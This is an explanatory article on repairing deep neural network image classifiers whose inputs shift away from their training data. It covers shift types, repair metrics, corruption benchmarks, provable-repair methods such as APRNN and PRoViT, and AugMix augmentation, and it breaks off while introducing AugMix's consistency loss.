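# Repairing deep neural networks when real-world inputs differ from their training data

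## What distribution shift is and what it means to repair a network

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a model's training data and the process that produces its inputs in use. A classifier trained on clear photographs may receive images taken through a foggy windscreen, and a diagnostic model built at one hospital may receive scans from another hospital's machine. Accuracy often falls in such cases, even though the model has not changed. Repair means changing a trained network to correct the failures people have observed, and similar ones nobody has yet seen, while keeping its correct behaviour. Most of the evidence on repair comes from image classification. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen repair methods, all of which their inventors had tested on image classification.

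### Classifiers, weights and training

A classifier is a program that takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label y from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A deep neural network does this in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) includes a test on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 727,626 adjustable numbers in 18 layers.

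The last layer yields a probability for each label, and a loss function converts that probability into a penalty. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training searches for the weights w that make the average loss over n labelled examples small:

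$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues this procedure from the trained weights, usually on a smaller dataset. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated pictures, with the same labels as the originals.

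A network can reach a low training loss partly by memorising its examples, so developers keep some labelled data out of training and use it as a test set. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy on new inputs if those inputs come from the same source. Under distribution shift, they come from a different one, so the estimate may be wrong.

### Three kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability of input x occurring together with label y in the process behind the training data, and Q(x, y) the same probability in deployment. A shift is any difference between P and Q. Either distribution factors in two ways, shown here for P:

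$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the relation P(y | x) between an input and its label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images are darker at night, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

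In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs with a given label, P(x | y), stays the same. During an influenza epidemic, for example, a larger share of patients has influenza, but the disease produces its usual symptoms.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, whose everyday names vary by region in the United States.

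Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. A new hospital may have both a different scanner and sicker patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that combines covariate and label shift, and notes criticism that assuming either one alone is insufficient for common tasks.

The kind of shift limits what any remedy can do. Under pure covariate shift, the expected loss in deployment equals a reweighted expected loss on the training distribution:

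$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

Developers can therefore give more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. The formula fails where P(x) is zero. If the training set contains no foggy pictures, reweighting cannot supply them, and the network needs new foggy pictures or imitations of them. Concept shift is harder to handle. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect this swap from unlabelled inputs. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives, so it has to assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed in this way.

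### How shifts arise in deployed systems

Some shifts are present from the day the data are collected. The same textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. The company struggled to get samples from healthy men of that age, so it used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would help with real patients.

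Others appear later, and they have two different sources. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a change in the data pipeline that records it. Its running example is a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also drop because a software fault stops the system from matching users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. The two cases can look identical in the recorded inputs, even though users in the second case are as active as ever. The proper remedy in that case is to restore the faulty table, because retraining the model would adapt it to a bug.

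Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, without new labels. The table gives the mean absolute error of three estimates.

| Assumption behind the estimate | Error when listening really fell | Error when the records were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The population has changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
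| The recording has changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Assuming the wrong source of shift gave a worse estimate than assuming no shift. The data were tables of user records and the faults were artificial, so these results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for image models. The source of a shift can also be ambiguous with images, since a run of dark pictures may come from nightfall or a failing sensor.

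### The repair problem

When a network's inputs have changed since training, its developers start the repair with the trained network and a repair set, a small collection of failing inputs with correct labels. They may not have the original training data, which Sotoudeh and Thakur note often consists of private medical records or sensitive intellectual property, or may have been lost. The task is to raise accuracy on similar failures outside the repair set without losing accuracy elsewhere.

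Sotoudeh and Thakur break repair into four requirements. The repaired network should classify the repair set correctly (efficacy) and do the same for similar inputs (generalisation). It should behave as before on dissimilar inputs (locality), and the repair should not take too long (efficiency). Efficacy alone is easy to achieve, because a lookup table of the failing inputs and their labels would be enough. Achieving generalisation and locality together is difficult. Fine-tuning on a few failures alone tends to overfit them, and every weight it changes also affects outputs that were already correct.

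One of the networks in *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) classified about 93% of clean test images correctly, but only about 43% after Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) was added. It misclassified 28,218 of the 50,000 noisy images. *DeepRepair* used 1,000 of these failures for repair and the other 27,218 to test whether the repair also worked on failures it had not used.

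### Four measures of a repair

Write f for the network before repair and f′ for the network after it. Acc(f, S) is the share of a labelled set S that f classifies correctly. Let S₁ be a set of inputs similar to the repair set but not in it, and S₂ a set of inputs unlike the repair set, usually clean test data. Sotoudeh and Thakur define generalisation and drawdown as differences in accuracy:

$$\text{Generalisation} = \mathrm{Acc}(f', S_1) - \mathrm{Acc}(f, S_1)$$

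$$\text{Drawdown} = \mathrm{Acc}(f, S_2) - \mathrm{Acc}(f', S_2)$$

The other two measures follow individual inputs through the repair. Repair rate is the share of earlier errors that the repair corrects. Negative flip rate, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use to compare old and new versions of a model, is the share of all test inputs that become regression faults, meaning inputs that f classified correctly and f′ does not:

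$$\text{Repair rate} = \frac{\#\{f(x)\neq y,\; f'(x)=y\}}{\#\{f(x)\neq y\}} \qquad \text{Negative flip rate} = \frac{\#\{f(x)=y,\; f'(x)\neq y\}}{N}$$

Here # is the number of inputs that satisfy the condition, and N is the size of the test set. You and colleagues also print the repair rate with N in its denominator, but their results fit only the version above. They report a repair rate of 22.54% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for a network that misclassified 2.1% of the test images, and dividing by N could not give a rate above 2.1%.

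An invented example shows how the four relate. A team repairs an animal classifier using a handful of foggy photographs that the classifier had mislabeled, then tests it on 200 other photographs.

| Test photographs | Right before and after | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foggy | 35 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| 100 clear | 88 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

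- Accuracy on foggy photographs rises from 40% to 65%, so generalisation is 25 percentage points.
- Accuracy on clear photographs falls from 94% to 90%, so drawdown is 4 points.
- The network had misclassified 60 foggy photographs and now gets 30 of those right, a repair rate of 50%.
- Six of the 100 clear photographs are regression faults, a negative flip rate of 6%.

Drawdown is smaller than the negative flip rate because two accidental corrections offset two of the six new errors. Sometimes corrections offset all the new errors. Yan and colleagues trained the same architecture twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from different random starting weights. Both networks scored 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would bring new errors on about 5.2% of the images without lowering accuracy. Such errors matter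 to people who have learned where a system is unreliable. One example, from You and colleagues, is doctors who are used to an older diagnostic model and don't know the new one's faults.

The choice of test set matters as much as the formula. In the example, nearly all the corrections are on photographs taken in fog, but a reader can't tell this from the repair rate (48%) and negative flip rate (5.5%) over all 200 photographs.

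### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and mean corruption error

To measure generalisation, researchers need many inputs that share a known defect. The usual source is a pair of benchmarks by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For ImageNet-C they took the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways:

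- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image. Many corruptions imitate effects with a physical cause, such as the Gaussian noise that can appear in low light or the motion blur from a moving camera. The programs vary the effect where possible, so no two images have the same fog. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its 10,000 test images at five severities give the 50,000 images per corruption that Yu and colleagues used.

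Error rates on different corruptions are not directly comparable, because fog hides an object more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Write e(f, c, s) for the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, and a(c, s) for AlexNet's error rate on the same images. The corruption error of f on c is then

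$$\mathrm{CE}(f,c) = \frac{e(f,c,1) + e(f,c,2) + \dots + e(f,c,5)}{a(c,1) + a(c,2) + \dots + a(c,5)}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 in 2019, with 57 on brightness and 89 on glass blur.

A network can have a lower mCE because it is more accurate overall, without withstanding corruption any better. ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Effective robustness, a later measure, similarly counts only the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's standard test accuracy predicts.

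Papers may also use different reference models and sets of corruptions to compute their scores. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) computes mCE on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18 as the reference and adds four extra corruptions, while *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) averages over 49 corruption types for models that process both images and text.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corrupted images only for testing and discouraged training on the same corruptions, but repair studies train on them when they use a repair set of, for example, foggy failures. A repaired network's score on fog is therefore not comparable with that of a network that never trained on fog. Splitting the failures randomly, as Yu and colleagues did, can also cause leakage, because each photograph appears at five severities and one version can end up in the repair set and another in the evaluation set.

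### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain synthetic corruptions, made by a program that edits existing test images. A natural shift is one found in newly collected data, such as photographs from another hospital or another camera. With synthetic corruptions, an experimenter can test a network on the same labeled picture with and without fog, so any loss of accuracy must come from the edit. Natural data rarely allow such a comparison, because lighting, viewpoint, equipment and the mix of objects can all change at once. Someone also has to label every new image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares results on synthetic and natural shifts, including video frames and ObjectNet, a separately collected set of object photographs.

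Whether a corruption counts as a shift depends on the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a large dataset gathered from the web. Blur and compression are therefore familiar to a model trained on such data. Scores on ImageNet-C have also improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for its seven-billion-parameter vision model, where lower is better, against 24.1 for its predecessor. Li and colleagues argue that high performance by web-trained models on these older benchmarks may reflect exposure to the distortions during training rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

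Simulated data can also lack details that matter in real use. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that added images from a video-game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to rely on it.

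## Single errors and a foggy test set: why a shift is harder to fix

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the same repair algorithm on photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled for no common reason and on foggy images of handwritten digits that another classifier had misclassified. The algorithm performs provable repair, which means that, given enough time, it either returns a network that is correct on the whole repair set or proves that no change to the chosen layer could achieve this. The guarantee does not cover other inputs, so a repair's effect on them has to be measured.

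### The two roles of a weight

The networks in these experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. A linear region is a set of inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their method on a tiny network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y. The first unit is off for positive inputs, so between 0 and 2 only the other two matter:

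$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad y = -h_2 + h_3$$

Unit h₂ is on throughout, and h₃ switches on at x = 1. The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1.

Doubling the weight from x to h₃ gives h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1). This changes the slope of the output wherever h₃ is on. It also makes h₃ switch on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which moves the border between two linear regions. A single weight therefore controls both the slope inside a region and the position of the region's border.

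This double role makes exact repair very hard. At x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 to 1.33 does not change the output, because h₃ is still off. Any further increase raises the output. With thousands of weights and many inputs, there are far too many combinations of these switches to check. Finding the right change to even one layer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method repaired only three inputs of a small aircraft network after running for days.

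### The decoupled network and the smallest repair

Their solution is to run two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output, but each of its units is on or off according to the matching unit in the activation copy, regardless of its own input. Before the repair, the copies have identical weights, so the pair gives exactly the same outputs as the original network. The repair changes only one layer of the value copy.

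For any given input, the pattern of on and off units now cannot change. A unit that is on passes its sum through, and a unit that is off gives zero. Everything after the changed layer consists of multiplying by constants and adding, so the output is linear in the changes. If Δ is the list of changes to the layer's weights, then

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

where N(x) is the old output, N′(x) the new one, and the matrix Jₓ holds the effect of each weight on each output. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation for small changes, but in the decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size. It would fail if the repair changed two layers at once, because their changes would multiply each other.

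In the small example, the original outputs are −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair has to bring the output at 0.5 into the range from −1 to −0.8, and the output at 1.5 into the range from −0.2 to 0. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to the three hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the constant −1 inside h₃. The output at 0.5 must fall by 0.3 to 0.5, and the output at 1.5 must rise by 0.8 to 1. The task is then

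$$\min_\Delta \; |\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|+|\Delta_3|+|\Delta_4|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 0.3 \le 0.5\,\Delta_2 \le 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \le 1.5\,(\Delta_3-\Delta_2)+\Delta_4 \le 1$$

This is a linear program, a search for the smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. (A standard trick with extra variables takes care of the absolute values.) Commercial solvers handle very large linear programs, but this one is small enough to solve by hand:

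- The requirement at 0.5 allows any Δ₂ from 0.6 to 1, and the smallest is 0.6.
- That choice lowers the output at 1.5 by 0.9, from −1 to −1.9. The output there must reach at least −0.2, so 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ has to be at least 1.7.
- A unit of Δ₃ contributes 1.5 and a unit of Δ₄ only 1, so the cheapest solution is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. Δ₁ has no effect at either input and stays at 0.

The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each at the edge of its permitted range. But the smallest change to the weights can still change the network's behaviour substantially. At x = 2, which neither requirement covers, the output goes from −1 to about 0.07. At x = 1, the output now jumps from −1.6 to −0.47, because h₃ still switches on there but its value at that point is no longer zero. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticise the decoupled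 network because it becomes discontinuous and because repairing one input can alter the output on inputs far away.

For each input, a classifier must score the correct label higher than every other label. This requirement is again a set of linear inequalities, one for each wrong label.

### From a line of images to key points

The same method can repair infinitely many inputs at once if they lie on a line. For example, mixing a clean picture of a digit with a foggy version of it, pixel by pixel and in every proportion, produces a straight line of images between the two. Sotoudeh and Thakur treat these images as the digit in different amounts of fog.

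The line crosses several linear regions, which divide it into segments. Along each segment, the scores change at a constant rate, and so does the correct digit's lead over any other. If that lead is positive at both ends of a segment, it is positive everywhere between them. The algorithm therefore only needs to constrain the ends, called key points. This works because the activation copy never changes, so the repair cannot move the borders between regions.

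To see the reduction in the small network, suppose its output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this interval in two, which gives four key points: 0.5 and 1 for the left piece, and 1 and 1.5 for the right. The border appears twice because the repaired output may jump there. On the left piece, the output at 0.5 must be at most −0.4, which requires Δ₂ ≥ −0.2, and the output at 1 must be at least −0.8, which requires Δ₂ ≤ −0.2. So Δ₂ must be exactly −0.2. The output on the right piece then runs from −0.8 to −0.7 without any further change, so every input in the interval satisfies the requirement.

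The number of regions grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and the tool Sotoudeh and Thakur used to find the borders works only on lines and two-dimensional planes. The images themselves can have any number of pixels. A line between two MNIST digits is one-dimensional, even though each digit has 784 pixels.

### 752 photographs with nothing in common

For unrelated errors, Sotoudeh and Thakur used natural adversarial examples (ImageNet-A), which are photographs that ImageNet classifiers commonly get wrong. In one, SqueezeNet labelled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. They reduced SqueezeNet to nine classes, and it then scored 93.6% on ordinary validation photographs but only 18.6% on the 752 adversarial ones. Then they repaired ten of its layers, one at a time, and measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points.

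| Photographs in the repair set | Best layer | Worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

With all 752 photographs, the algorithm found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the other. The best repair took eight and a half minutes. Fine-tuning all the weights also corrected every photograph, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by two to three times as much as the best repair did. This comparison is somewhat biased towards provable repair, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer by its drawdown on the same photographs they report. Repairing the worst layers reduced accuracy far more than fine-tuning did. Layers near the output were generally safer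 to repair, which would give a developer some guidance in choosing one.

They report no generalisation results for this experiment. They could have repaired 100 of the photographs and tested on the other 652, but they judged that the images shared no feature that would let a repair generalise. Another of their baselines indirectly supports this. It fine-tuned one layer on three quarters of the repair set and stopped when accuracy on the remaining quarter began to fall. It never classified more than 28% of the photographs correctly, which suggests that learning some of them did little to help it classify the rest.

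### 100 lines from clear to foggy digits

The fog experiment used a three-layer network that correctly classified 96.5% of clean MNIST digits but only 19.5% of 10,000 foggy ones. The repair set contained 10, 25, 50 or 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to its foggy version. The 100 lines produced 16,024 key points, with about 80 segments per line. Fine-tuning cannot use a whole line, so it used the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines.

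Each cell below gives generalisation to the foggy test digits, followed by drawdown on the clean ones, both in percentage points.

| Lines | Provable repair, layer 2 | Provable repair, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 56.0 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 22.4 / 36.5 |
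| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | 55.8 / 4.7 | −8.2 / 85.2 (timed out) |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 37.7 / 31.4 |

Repairing layer 3 with 100 lines raised accuracy on foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 96.5% to 90.6%. The repair took 18 seconds. Unlike with the photographs, correcting some failures clearly helped with others.

Fine-tuning did even better at its lower learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. With 100 lines it reached 79.5% on foggy digits and 93.3% on clean ones, in under two seconds. It beat the layer-3 repair on both measures with 25, 50 and 100 lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that better generalisation from fine-tuning came with higher drawdown. That is true compared with the layer-2 repair, but not with the layer-3 repair.

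Fine-tuning did much worse at the higher learning rate. With 50 lines, it had not converged after 1,000 passes through the data, and the resulting network read only about 11% of clean digits correctly, roughly the rate of guessing. Both settings came from a small manual search, so neither was an obvious mistake. A team with spare labelled examples, both foggy and clean, could easily tell which setting was better. With only ten lines, provable repair did better on both measures than fine-tuning at either setting. It also guarantees the correct label at every point on every line, whereas fine-tuning guarantees nothing between the sampled points.

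### Patching one region at a time

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights unchanged. It finds the linear region around a failing input and adds a small network that corrects the output there. One part of this patch computes the correction. The other part equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a narrow margin outside it, so the correction fades out without a jump. Linear regions that do not touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that were correct remain correct.

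This works well for isolated errors. Fu and Li used REASSURE to correct an MNIST network's errors on 100 test images, and its accuracy on the test set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The decoupled method corrected the same 100 errors, but accuracy fell to 96.1%. They also corrected errors on 50 ImageNet-A photographs in an AlexNet cut down to ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3% with REASSURE, and to 68.9% with the decoupled method.

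The rise on MNIST was no larger than the repair itself, since 100 images are 1% of the 10,000 in the test set. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested repair under a shift by repairing three MNIST networks on 100 foggy digits and measuring accuracy on 9,000 others. They included a lookup table of the 100 images as a baseline. Their method, APRNN, is in the last column. The cells again give generalisation and drawdown.

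| Network | Lookup table | REASSURE | Decoupled network | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 23.3 / 2.1 | 31.5 / 1.3 |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 19.1 / 2.7 |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 24.7 / 1.4 |

All four methods corrected every digit in the repair set. REASSURE also corrects any other failure in a patched region, but it did no better than the lookup table, probably because the regions of such a network are so small and numerous that few or none of the 9,000 digits fell into a patched one. It also took over four hours on the largest network, and each patch added 164,851 parameters to a network that started with 89,610.

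### Repairing larger networks

APRNN changes the original network's weights, so the repaired network is no larger or slower. It has no second copy to hold the pattern of units in place, so its linear program requires that the repair not switch any unit on or off for any repair input. The output is then linear in the weights of one layer, together with the constants added in that layer and all later ones. This requirement excludes some valid repairs, so the method can fail even when a repair exists.

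Tao and colleagues also repaired two large ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, on which their version of the decoupled method ran out of memory. They repaired each network using 50 misclassified photographs with medium-severity fog. Generalisation was 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19, with drawdown of 1.3 and 0.02. But the test images were the same 50 photographs in thinner and thicker fog, which is a much easier test than new photographs. When they repaired networks using natural adversarial examples, they too reported no figure for generalisation, for the same reason as Sotoudeh and Thakur.

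In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur extended the approach to vision transformers, which classify an image by cutting it into patches and computing how the patches relate. Their method, PRoViT, changes only the last layer, which is already linear in its weights and so needs neither a second copy nor conditions on the units. With 1,000 labels, the standard linear program ran out of memory beyond 700 images. PRoViT therefore changes only the weights that belong to labels in the repair set. It requires the correct label's new score to exceed both the other new scores and the highest old score, which guarantees the right answer. One variant fine-tunes the last layer instead, and another fine-tunes it briefly and then solves the linear program for the errors that remain.

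One study repaired two transformers on photographs with fog, frost, snow and added brightness, using between 2,000 and 10,000 images from 4 to 20 classes. Accuracy on other photographs of the same classes, altered in the same ways, rose by 31 to 54 points. Repair with the linear program lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.05 points, while fine-tuning the last layer lowered it by up to 4.3. Fine-tuning all layers of one transformer on four classes reduced its accuracy on clean images from 77% to under 0.2%. A network that used only those four of the 1,000 labels could score at most 0.4%, so the fine-tuned transformer had probably almost stopped using the other 996.

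The same approach did not transfer to older designs. On ResNet152, the linear program lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points, and last-layer fine-tuning lowered it by 78. Nawas and colleagues leave explaining why to future work.

Their test also left out weather-damaged images of the classes that weren't repaired. They measured generalisation only on weather-damaged images of the repaired classes, and drawdown only on clean images. If a repair on street signs and traffic lights made the network more likely to label any foggy image a traffic light, both scores could still look excellent.

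Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, compared PRoViT with their own method, which searches for better values of selected weights. They tried to repair common errors on ordinary test images, such as mistaking one class for another, using repair sets with at most 56 failures. They applied PRoViT to a block inside the transformer instead of the last layer, so the results are for an adapted version. PRoViT's linear program exceeded a 30-minute limit in five of nine cases on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Its fine-tuning variant was usually much faster than their method and corrected 10% more of the unseen target errors on average, but it also misclassified 20% more of the images that had been correct before the repair.

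Researchers have also applied provable repair to language models. *WARP* (2026) repairs the second-to-last layer of a transformer that classifies text, because the final layer of a two-class model has too few weights to satisfy a large repair set. Its optimisation problem constrains the repair both to correct errors and to preserve existing behaviour.

### Why a shift is harder

With single errors, the goal is a list. The repaired network f′ has to satisfy

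$$f'(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

and a developer can check this by running it n times. With a shift, the goal concerns a distribution. With P for training and Q for deployment, as before, the task is roughly

$$\min_{f'} \; \Pr_{Q}\big[f'(x)\neq y\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{P}\big[f'(x)\neq y\big] \le \Pr_{P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big] + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the drawdown that the developer will accept. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, only estimate them from samples, and a perfect score on the repair set says little about them. REASSURE and the lookup table had perfect scores and corrected no other foggy digits.

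The infinite number of inputs in Q is only part of the difficulty. Tao and colleagues repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 102 seconds to obey five safety rules on every valid input. That network has only five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft, and the rules are inequalities on those numbers. No one knows how to write such inequalities for all foggy photographs of a street sign, and a hundred lines cover only a very small part of a space with 784 dimensions.

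The repair set is also too small to determine the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected the same 100 photographs by changing each of ten layers in turn, and the drawdown ranged from 3.6 to 39.0 points. Every repair satisfied the full list, so the list alone was not enough to identify a good one. Choosing the smallest change to the weights determines a repair mathematically, but that criterion contains no information about fog. Adding more failures helps, though slowly. Ten times as many lines raised the generalisation of the layer-2 repair from 30.7 to 42.9 points. In a deployed system, someone has to find and label each of those failures.

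In the fog experiment, the researchers also knew the cause. They had a clean original of every foggy digit, which allowed them to draw the lines, and 10,000 more foggy digits to test on. A hospital that finds 100 misread scans from a new machine has no clean versions of them. Its engineers may not know whether the cause is contrast, resolution or a different mix of patients, or even whether there is a single cause. Without knowing this, they cannot be sure which other scans are similar enough to test whether a repair generalises.

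Finally, clean inputs usually keep arriving after the shift. A patch for a single error can be so narrow that it affects almost nothing else, but a repair for fog has to affect images that nobody has listed, and a change that broad tends to affect clean images too. In the two tables on foggy digits, every repair that improved accuracy on unseen foggy digits also lost some accuracy on clean ones, though the size of the loss depends on the method. In all three comparisons, APRNN gained more accuracy on unseen foggy digits than the decoupled network and lost less on clean ones.

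A shift is easier to fix in one respect, because its failures share a cause and a few examples can correct many others. Repairing 100 lines led to about 4,600 additional correct answers on the foggy test digits, while repairing 752 adversarial photographs led to no known corrections beyond those photographs. Errors without a shift can also share a cause. With a few dozen examples of each confusion they targeted, Ishimoto and colleagues corrected an average of 74.7% of the unseen ones. But a repair can correct every error on a list, whereas even the best repair of the foggy digits, by fine-tuning, left the network 17 points below its original accuracy on clean ones.

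## Augmenting training data before failures are seen: AugMix and SENSEI

The repair methods described so far all start from a repair set. Developers who expect a shift but have no failures yet can instead use data augmentation, adding altered examples to the training data in advance. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes this as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Choosing the alterations is difficult. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on blurred images still failed on other types of blur, or on blur with different settings.

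AugMix applies a new random mixture of alterations to an image each time the network trains on it. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, which searches for the alteration that the current network handles worst. Both methods work during the original training, so they prevent failures rather than repair them. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, learn the alterations from collected failures.

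### How AugMix mixes an image

AugMix alters images with simple operations such as rotating, shifting, shearing, posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). Hendrycks and colleagues left out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and all noise and blur, because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

For each training image x, the program builds three chains, each consisting of one to three randomly chosen operations. It applies each chain to x separately, mixes the three results pixel by pixel, and then mixes the outcome with the original:

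$$x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x), \qquad x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The weight m comes from a Beta distribution, which produces a random number between 0 and 1. At the default setting, every list of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of m.

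Suppose the program draws w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and m = 0.4. The original then has a weight of 0.4 in the final image, and the chains share the remaining 0.6. The table shows the calculation for one pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Version of the image | Brightness of the pixel | Weight in the final image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.40 | 40.0 |
| Rotated | 160 | 0.30 | 48.0 |
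| Shifted, then posterised | 64 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| Sheared, then solarised | 55 | 0.12 | 6.6 |

The final pixel has a brightness of 106. Mixing lets AugMix use many combinations of operations without destroying the picture. A long chain of operations can make an object unrecognisable, but the original image contributes half of the final image on average.

### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two such mixtures of every image and trains the network to give all three versions similar probabilities. Let p be the network's probabilities for the original, p′ and p″ those for the two mixtures, and M the average of the three. The loss is

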